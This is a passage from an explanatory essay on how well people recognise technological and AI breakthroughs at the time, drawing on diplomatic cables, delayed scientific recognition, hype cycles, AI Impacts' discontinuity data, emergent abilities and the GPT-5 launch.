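It also makes scoring possible. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and squares it, so lower is better. A hypothetical forecaster who gave a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 20 percent would receive

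(1 − 0.05)² = 0.90.

If she later remembered having said 30 percent, she would calculate her penalty as (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. This small memory error would almost halve the penalty and give her less reason to change how she forecasts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the most extreme form of this danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

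Steinhardt did better after seeing his mistakes. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023, this time assigning probabilities across the full range of possible scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Two results from one forecaster could be luck, particularly because the same models tend to do well on both tests. Machine learning researchers in a larger tournament in late 2022 also predicted these benchmarks reasonably well, in Steinhardt's view, while the experienced forecasters there still guessed too low.

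Even as forecasts of benchmark scores improved, other advances still surprised experts. In mid-2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning experts about more practical milestones, such as writing an essay for a high-school history class. The experts expected several of these to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. In a 2016 survey, experts had been too cautious about language but too optimistic about games and robotics.

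A forecasting contest can only score predictions on questions that somebody thought to ask. A contest in early 2020 might well have asked for GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, but probably not whether the model could unscramble words, or whether people would rather write prompts than fine-tune, which nostalgebraist misjudged. For these surprises, timestamped comments from the period remain the best evidence, even though nobody can score them.

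## Whether past inventions and events were recognised at the time

Comments made when an event or invention was new show what people thought of it then, but not how often such opinions turn out to be right. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse all of it. He argued that even this chronicler could not know how significant today's events are, because historians will judge them partly by what they lead to, which has not happened yet.

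On 14 July 1789, such a chronicler would have known every detail of the storming of the Bastille. To see its significance, he would also have had to predict the French Revolution and how it would change people's ideas about who has the right to govern. Similarly, people now consider GPT-2 important partly because GPT-3 followed it and worked. In February 2019, even someone who knew everything about GPT-2 could not have known whether that would happen.

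Danto's argument rules out certainty, but people can still make good guesses because later events are often partly predictable. People immediately hailed the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic, and historians still agree. Judging how good such guesses usually are requires counting the wrong ones too.

### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) examined whether events were recognised as important at the time, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine business, such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09 percent, for the official documentary history of American foreign policy.

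The diplomats had not rated their cables for historical importance, so the researchers built a score from 22 markings the diplomats had put on them, such as the level of secrecy and whether a cable required the president's attention. Two historians read hundreds of cables and decided how much each marking should count. The researchers then checked how well a high score predicted which cables historians would select.

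Two numbers describe how well such a prediction works. Precision is the share of the cables picked out by the score that historians also selected. Recall is the share of the historians' selection that the score picked out. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect method has an F1 of 1, and F1 can never be more than twice the lower of precision and recall. Calling every cable historic gives perfect recall, but precision is so low that F1 is close to zero.

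Risi and colleagues started with one routine cable for each selected cable, then added more routine cables. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Routine cables per selected cable | F1 of the authors' markings | F1 of calling every cable historic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the full set) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

F1 falls even though the diplomats' markings are the same in every row. Suppose a method picks out 80 percent of important cables and, by mistake, 6 percent of routine ones. In a balanced sample with 1,000 of each, it finds 800 important cables and 60 routine ones, so its F1 is 0.86. In a sample with 1,132 times as many routine cables, 6 percent of them is 67,920. The 800 hits are now about 1 percent of the cables it picks out, and F1 drops to 0.02. (The researchers' 0.05 is higher because they chose the best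 cut-off for each sample.)

The team also approximated Danto's chronicler with a machine-learning model that used the text of each cable and thousands of other features. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices from those years, then tested it on the cables from 1979. Historians had selected 168 of that year's roughly 322,000 cables.

| Cables from 1979 | Authors' markings | Trained model |
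|---|---|---|
| Picked out and selected by historians (hits) | 17 | 27 |
| Picked out but not selected (false positives) | 753 | 173 |
| Selected but missed (false negatives) | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 17 ÷ 770 = 2.2% | 27 ÷ 200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17 ÷ 168 = 10.1% | 27 ÷ 168 = 16.1% |

A cable that its author picked out was about 42 times as likely as a random one to end up in the historians' selection, but 98 percent of the cables picked out this way did not. The trained model had much higher precision, although it had learned from choices that historians made decades later, which nobody could have done in 1979. The two methods found mostly different cables, with only three hits in common, and together they found 41 of the 168.

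### How much the cables show

The diplomats did better than these figures suggest. Of the ten highest-scoring cables in the collection, eight concerned the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The historians needed only a few of the many cables that a major event produced. Of the trained model's 173 false positives, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its true positives. If those 83 count as correct, the model's precision rises to 55 percent.

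This correction does not help with the cables the model missed. One of the selected cables it ranked lowest was part of a review of a policy against hiring gay people. The State Department had treated the cable as unclassified administrative business. Historians find it important because of later events in the history of gay rights, which fits Danto's argument well.

The markings are also an imperfect record of what diplomats thought. An official may mark a cable as secret to protect a source, without believing that anyone will care about it in thirty years. The later judgement depended on a few historians' subjective choices, as the sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019). The trained model's performance also doesn't set a limit on what any observer could do, since a better model might find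 more.

Narrowing down the candidates is much easier than identifying the important ones. When the researchers adjusted their model to miss as few of the historians' selected cables as possible, it could discard 96 percent of all cables and still keep 80 percent of the selected ones. Only one or two in every hundred of the remaining cables would be ones that historians had selected. Observers may therefore be able to list many candidates for historical importance without knowing which will later be considered important.

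New AI models resemble the cables in that many appear, few prove historic, and people judge them at once. But there are far fewer models, which makes false positives less of a problem. If 35 of the 3,545 models in Epoch AI's database prove historic, there will be about 100 ordinary models for each historic one, and at that ratio the diplomats' F1 was 0.24. People can also test a new model, whereas a diplomat could only guess what would follow from a meeting. However, developers keep improving an invention, so its importance may depend on versions that do not exist yet, whereas a cable does not change after it is sent.

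### Inventions whose uses came later

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which people failed to foresee an invention's uses, even after they knew that it worked. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser. They explained that light had never been important to communications, so the invention had little to do with the company's business. When the transistor became public, the *New York Times* gave it a small item on an inside page, in its weekly "News of Radio" column, and suggested that it might lead to better hearing aids.

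The lawyers' mistake is easier to understand because a laser can't carry telephone calls over long distances without a suitable glass fibre, and the fibres of the early 1960s were not good enough. Rosenberg calls the fibre a complement to the laser. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000. To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to predict progress in fibres as well as in lasers. As late as 1981, an excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not discuss fibre optics.

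Many important inventions found their main uses outside the field they came from. Engineers built the first steam engines to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of them only as pumps. In 1956, Howard Aiken, a computing pioneer at Harvard, still thought of the computer as a machine for scientific calculation. He said that if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered.

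New inventions are often poor versions of what they will become. In the late 1940s, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, did not expect a large market for computers. Rosenberg thinks he was not far wrong about the computers of that time. ENIAC, the first electronic computer, filled a huge room and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes, which made it very unreliable. Watson's mistake, like that of many of GPT-2's critics, was to judge the machine as it was and overlook how much engineers would improve it.

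Experts can also misjudge what is technically possible. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether gas turbines could power aircraft. It concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing piston engines weighed little more than one pound per horsepower. Within a year, the British settled the question by running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. It can take decades, however, for an invention's usefulness to become clear. Electric generators came into use in the early 1880s, yet only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910. Factories had to change their layout to get the full benefit, and electrification did not raise measured productivity much until the 1920s.

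Some people did foresee how an invention would be used. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected it to carry private messages between two points, such as a ship and the shore. David Sarnoff, who later led the company RCA, imagined it bringing news and music into every home. Sarnoff's correct prediction shows that people could think of the idea at the time, but not that anyone could have known he was right, because when many people make different predictions, one may be right by luck.

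Rosenberg's cases can't tell us how common such oversights are. He calls them "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose innovations that proved important, so the same selection effect applies. Bell's lawyers may have rejected many other ideas that were useless, and Rosenberg notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. An invention can also succeed technically but fail commercially, as the supersonic airliner Concorde did, losing British and French taxpayers billions of dollars.

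His explanations are more useful than the anecdotes because they suggest when early recognition should be easy. Biologists recognised AlphaFold 2 within days, partly because they already had uses for protein structures. GPT-3 was more like the laser, because it reached the general public only after OpenAI had added the complements that turned it into ChatGPT.

### Delayed recognition in science

Researchers can measure how long a scientific paper took to gain recognition, because later authors cite the work they use. They call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for such papers among 22 million published over more than a century.

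Their measure, the beauty coefficient B, compares a paper's citations with a straight line. The line runs from the number of citations in the year of publication to the number in the paper's best year. If c is the actual number of citations in a given year and ℓ is the height of the line in that year, then

B = the sum of (ℓ − c) ÷ max(1, c) over all years up to the best one.

Suppose a paper receives no citations for ten years and ten citations in the eleventh. The line rises by one citation a year, so the yearly shortfalls run from 0 to 9 and add up to a B of 45. If the paper's citations had grown steadily by one a year, B would be 0. A paper that went uncited for a century and then received 100 citations in a year would have a B of 4,950. Dividing by c means that early citations reduce the score.

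These are some of the 15 papers with the highest scores:

| Paper | Published | Citations took off |
|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 |

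As with the laser, a later development increased interest in the graphite oxide paper. Physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making similar sheets. A paper's late success often came from other fields, as it did for the inventions Rosenberg described. For about 80 percent of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

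How common delayed recognition is depends on the cutoff used. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, and concluded that the phenomenon is "not exceptional". But 99 percent of the papers had a B below about 33, so the imaginary paper that waited ten years for its ten citations would already be in the top 1 percent.

Most papers never become important, however, so the share of all papers that succeed late does not show how often important papers succeed late. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes early credit as the usual pattern among well-cited papers, with most of it arriving within three to five years, and delayed recognition as fairly rare. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan recalls his earlier finding that the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, the less likely it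 is ever to become popular.

Citations also exaggerate some of the delays. The physicist Niels Bohr published a reply to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen in 1935, so their paper had been noticed by then. Scientists may also use a well-known result without citing the original paper. Different groups can also recognise the same work at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delays separately in citations from papers and from patents, for 852,919 papers. The correlation between the two delays was only 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so knowing that scientists were slow to notice a paper is almost no help in judging whether inventors were slow too.

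### Technologies that were prominent and then vanished

Old lists of promising technologies are one starting point for learning how often people are too enthusiastic. The consulting firm Gartner has published such a list since 1995. It places each technology on a curve called the hype cycle, which rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly as people find practical uses.

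Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed two decades of these lists. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reproduces the opening of his article, which describes how differently the technologies of 1995 turned out. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became too common to attract comment. Emergent computing dropped out of discussion. Speech recognition seemed almost ready but took decades longer to mature.

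According to a summary by TechRecipe, more than 50 of the over 200 technologies in Mullany's review appeared on Gartner's list only once. About 20 percent of those that Gartner followed for several years faded without becoming mainstream, including WiMAX, a wireless internet standard. Podcasting appeared only once but is now an ordinary part of the media, so dropping off the list is not always a sign of failure.

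The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption, and that many others become widely used without these swings. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that reach the disappointment stage never recover. These figures weaken the common defence that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success.

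Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for it in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies followed the general pattern. The results depend on how researchers measure excitement and which technologies they include. The evidence that many prominent technologies fade is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

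Unlike Rosenberg's cases, Gartner's lists include technologies that failed, but only those its analysts had noticed, so they are a poor guide to what everyone overlooked. The critic David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the curve in 2006, already past the peak and the trough. Anyone relying on earlier lists would have missed them.

### IBM's Watson

In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson, named after the same Thomas Watson, beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. The win was good evidence of capability because Watson had to interpret clues full of wordplay and answer within seconds, without internet access, against proven opponents.

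IBM then promoted Watson for medicine, especially cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project, according to University of Texas auditors, and shelved it before it got beyond pilot tests. The auditors examined contracts and spending, not whether the system gave good advice, so their report does not show that the technology was at fault. But IBM's wider Watson health business also disappointed, and in January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of it to an investment firm.

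Watson's quiz-show victory in 2011 gave little evidence of how useful it would be in a hospital. A quiz clue has one short answer that the programme's makers already know, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete and good doctors can disagree about the best treatment. An observer could have pointed this out at the time, although it would have been harder to predict that IBM would fail to adapt Watson to hospital work.

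A sample of AI milestones has to include Watson to avoid the selection effect. It is reasonable to call Watson a false positive if the claim was that it would transform medicine. But someone who predicted in 2011 that computers able to answer questions in ordinary language would become very important was right, even though the systems that fulfilled the prediction, such as ChatGPT, came from a different line of research.

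## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

If technologies rarely leap ahead of their trends, a claim that a new AI model has done so needs stronger evidence. The research group AI Impacts spent several years studying how often such leaps happen. Because AI's records are short, the group looked at ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, some with records going back thousands of years.

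AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers chose what to study. They collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many from readers, friends and question-and-answer sites, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each suggestion, they looked for a relevant measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and historical data on it. They left out many suggestions for lack of data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas.

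For each new record in a trend, the researchers calculated how early it had come:

years ahead = (new record − previous record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the previous record.

This calculation is the same as the months-of-trend one, except that it uses years and subtracts the waiting time. A record counted as a jump if it came more than 10 years early and as a large jump if it came more than 100 years early. A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough to make the departure clear, and the group called jumps that met this test "robust".

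### A bridge 132 years early

The George Washington Bridge, which links New York and New Jersey, opened in 1931. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the trend before it. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span of a suspension bridge (the distance between two supports) grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.767 metres a year. The new bridge's main span was 1,067 metres, so

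years ahead = (1,067 − 564) ÷ 3.767 − 2 ≈ 132.

The bridge was exceptional by other accounts too. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* describes the bridge's span as virtually double that of its largest predecessor.

The figure of 132 years assumes that the record grows by a fixed number of metres a year. One could equally assume a fixed percentage, which would be about 1.1 percent a year for the same period. At that rate, the record would have taken 56 years to grow from 564 to 1,067 metres, so the bridge would be only 54 years early and would no longer count as a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* acknowledges that neither pattern fits the history of bridges well, and that the size of the jumps depends heavily on the trend chosen.

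### Ten events

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend, and 39 of them were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of these events.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
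| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
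| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

These figures show how far a measure jumped ahead of its trend, which is different from how much the jump surprised people. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 1,300 years ahead of the trend. But the first had worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Korzekwa points out that the second performed about as well as a typical good cable of its day. Someone in 1865 who knew about cables would have wondered when anyone would fund another attempt, but would have expected a huge improvement if it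 succeeded.

### Large jumps and important technologies

Some of the largest jumps had little effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years before selling it. It was too big for the usual repair docks, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and the gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air. It was a poor weapon because its shells carried little explosive and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

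Several famous technologies produced no clear jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results for comparison. Whitney's cotton gin, which many historians consider revolutionary, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are unreliable. The capacity of transatlantic cables grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018, even when optical fibre replaced copper.

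Penicillin shows that a technology can matter for reasons that a measure doesn't capture. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but the fastest fall began slightly too early for penicillin to explain it. Grace found that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug in patients who completed treatment. But it was far less unpleasant to take, so more patients probably finished it. She found no readily available figures for that improvement. Penicillin also cures many other infections, but the group did not check the trends for those.

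Grace's impression was that how far a technology jumped ahead of its trend was loosely connected to how important it was. Nuclear weapons, for example, were both a huge jump and hugely important. She did not test this systematically, and a handful of examples can't show how strong the connection is.

Jumps were more common in features that are not a product's main purpose. The group examined 16 such features, including the size of ships and the height of buildings, and found 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. One likely reason is that engineers can set a record for one feature by sacrificing others, as the designers of the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and explosive power for range.

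A jump can also be the start of faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the record temperature went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. Even if it holds, the faster progress may not last. The Egyptians broke the height record with five pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

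### The base rate

About 32 percent of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose many of these trends because someone suspected a jump, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how often similar trends jump. The figures could also be too low, because the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

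The rate also depends on what one counts. Each trend averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. On average, 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps, which is probably the most relevant figure for judging a new AI model.

Even ten years is a much higher standard than people usually have in mind for AI. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a model ten years ahead would have to gain 140 points at once, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model that came two years early would astonish AI researchers but still not count as a jump by AI Impacts' definition. The study is good evidence that 100-year jumps are rare, but it provides little evidence about how often a fast-moving technology gets a year or two ahead of its trend.

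### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

Google DeepMind relied on evidence about how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends in its 2025 paper on AI safety. The company plans to test its safety measures on existing models and correct them before more capable ones arrive. This works only if the next models are not drastically more capable, so the paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort.

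DeepMind argues that large jumps are rare wherever many people are trying hard to improve something. The work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the smaller problems are instead alternative routes to the same goal, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so one success makes less difference. AI Impacts' data give this some support, though from very few trends. Among six measures that came close to a product's main purpose, such as cotton cleaned per day, the group found only two jumps, neither large.

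The paper cites Grace's work to conclude that the base rate is relatively low and that the arguments for treating AI as an exception are not compelling, though not decisively so. AI Impacts used similar wording in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which it wrote when it had verified only about five jumps. By 2020 the investigation had found many more, which led Grace to consider them "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". DeepMind can still reasonably call large jumps rare.

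DeepMind's assumption also relates a new model's gain to the resources that produced it, such as computing power and research effort, whereas commentators compare the gain with the time elapsed. If a company suddenly spends ten times as much on training, its next model may be far ahead of the trend over time and still be exactly as capable as expected from its computing power. DeepMind expects that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress enormously, but says its assumption would still hold because research effort would have risen too.

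### Thresholds

The counterargument is that steady progress can have sudden results once it crosses a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped, even though aeroplanes had improved gradually over those 16 years.

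The intercontinental missile is a more extreme case. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is travelling at thousands of miles an hour when it starts to coast. The first missile to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, unless aeroplanes had become that fast first.

AI models might similarly get better at every part of a long research project for years without being able to finish one. DeepMind considers thresholds the most convincing argument for future jumps, but replies that other technologies have thresholds too and still rarely make large jumps. This is a fair answer for technologies in general, but a weaker one for a measure known to have a threshold, because thresholds explain at least two of AI Impacts' ten events. Grace adds that people could have predicted the missile's jump from the speed of rockets, which was rising faster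 than that of aeroplanes.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts measured the time needed to send 140 characters. The first cable was slower than a ship for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so a researcher who had measured long letters instead would have found no progress. Similarly, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

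A test with a maximum score can hide the size of a jump. On the hardest proteins in the CASP contest, the best scores rose from about 20 in 1994 to about 60 in 2018, or 1.67 points a year. AlphaFold 2 then scored 87, about 14 years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula. That counts as a jump, but not a large one. Even a perfect score of 100 would have been only 22 years ahead, so no system could have made a large jump on this scale.

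In AI, the main dispute about measures concerns "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the term for language models in 2022 to describe abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and so could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose steeply.

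Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring had produced most of these sudden rises. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, most of the apparent jumps came from two scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers switched to measures that give partial credit, the same models' scores rose much more smoothly.

The effect is stronger for a ten-step task than for the few digits of GPT-3's sums. If a model must get every step right, and gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five successive hypothetical models.

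| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 89% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 90.4% |

Each model is 10 points more accurate on each step than the one before. The success rate on the whole task rises by 2 points from the first model to the second, and by 59 points from the fourth to the fifth. If researchers tested only the first, third and fifth models, the ability would seem to appear with almost no warning. Real tasks are less tidy, since a model may notice and correct a mistake, or one mistake may cause several more.

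Schaeffer's explanation does not cover every case, and DeepMind's review found a few dramatic gains. GPT-3 went from near chance to more than 90 percent on a set of mathematical word problems. GPT-4 did the same on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Both gains came with roughly ten times as much computing power or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict, but forecasts for models with ten times the computing power were still wrong by up to 20 points.

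DeepMind also identified a weakness in Schaeffer's argument, even though it supports DeepMind's own position. The argument may involve hindsight bias, because researchers may find the measure that makes progress look smooth only after they have seen the jump. Before the jump, they would not have known which measure to follow.

People who use a model usually care whether it finishes the task, so a jump that comes from the scoring can still matter to them. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to do the ten-step task by hand and 20 minutes to check whether a model has done it correctly. If the model has failed, the employee does the whole task by hand. With the fourth model, the average time is 20 + 0.688 × 60, or about 61 minutes, so the firm has no reason to use it. With the fifth, the average is about 26 minutes. The firm could have predicted this change from the accuracy of the first four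 models only if it had measured each step separately and known how many steps the task required.

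## GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025): how the choice of baseline decides the verdict

OpenAI numbers its main language models, and people have come to treat each new number as a unit of progress. Commentators who called GPT-5 a small step in August 2025 were judging it against the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The step from one GPT number to the next isn't a constant unit, because OpenAI decides when to use the next number. GPT-3 followed GPT-2 after 15 months, GPT-4 followed GPT-3 after 34, and GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after 29. In between, the company released models under other names. Obsolete argued that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for o3, the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which raised the best scores on some very hard tests by ten points or more. The model released in August 2025 would then have had a different name, without any change in its abilities.

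### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to put numbers on the generations in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He counted what went into the models in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He added the growth in computing power to the growth in efficiency, meaning better training methods that reach the same performance with less computing:

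orders of magnitude = log₁₀(growth in computing power) + log₁₀(growth in efficiency).

If a developer uses 1,000 times as much computing power and methods that are 100 times as efficient, the total increase is 3 + 2 = 5 orders of magnitude.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
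| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of 5 |

The figures for computing power came from Epoch AI's estimates. The efficiency figures are less certain, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods and the best data was about image recognition. Aschenbrenner also described a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which he could not put on this scale. It covers changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason in steps or use tools.

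He translated these inputs into abilities by comparing the models with children. GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student. An increase of about five orders of magnitude had taken models from preschool to the end of high school, so he reasoned that another five should take them as far again. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

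The counting is reasonable, but the conclusion holds only if school ages form a scale with equal steps. Nobody has defined what is as far above a high-school student as the student is above a preschooler. Lawfare called the high-school comparison the first "leap of faith" and noted that the rest of the argument uses it as a baseline. The models also didn't resemble children of any age very closely. GPT-2 could write a fairly coherent paragraph, but by Aschenbrenner's account it could barely count to five. He conceded that the comparison was "difficult and flawed".

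Part of the first jump would also be hard to repeat. GPT-2 was a small experiment, so OpenAI could increase computing power about a hundredfold within a year by using a whole data centre for GPT-3. Later increases required new, much larger data centres.

The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can judge its main claim yet. Public data up to mid-2025 roughly matched his estimates of computing power and efficiency. He also expected models to think for much longer before answering and to turn from chatbots into agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months after the essay, and agents for programming were in daily use by 2026. He expected a company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, but none did. He had warned that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train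 on.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and announced "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". In *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5*, Sutherland quoted the announcement and ran some quick tests comparing the new model with GPT-4. He found it better with photographs and large datasets but still clumsy at repeating text, and judged it an advance overall.

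Others were less impressed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published the same day, quoted John Licato, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of South Florida. Licato said researchers keep making minor changes, and "when you've had enough of those minor changes, you call it a major release". He did not think this was unusual in science, but said real improvements were getting harder to achieve. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

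According to Obsolete, *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* reporter which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU and HumanEval. GPT-4 had already scored so high on both that neither left room for another jump of the same size.

Some of the disappointment had little to do with capability. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes glitches that frustrated many early users. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, and users couldn't tell which of GPT-5's component models was answering them. Sam Altman had raised expectations by comparing the new model to having a PhD adviser on any topic.

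Wildeford had a better reason for his verdict. He compared GPT-5 with its current rivals, and on Deep Research Bench, his favourite test of research ability, GPT-5 won by less than the margin of error. That is good evidence that GPT-5 was not far ahead of its competitors, but it doesn't show whether the whole group had slowed down.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4, and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared the two steps on benchmarks that were popular at the time of each and found dramatic gains in both. It favoured tests on which the older model had struggled. For three tests, nobody had published scores for the original GPT-4, so Epoch AI used later versions, which probably understates the gains to GPT-5 on those tests.

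The choice of benchmarks makes the result less informative than it looks. A test on which the old model did badly leaves the new one room to improve, and researchers tend to lose interest in tests where scores don't improve. This method would make nearly every generation look like a large step, even during a moderate slowdown. Epoch described the comparison as difficult and subjective, and planned a more objective one.

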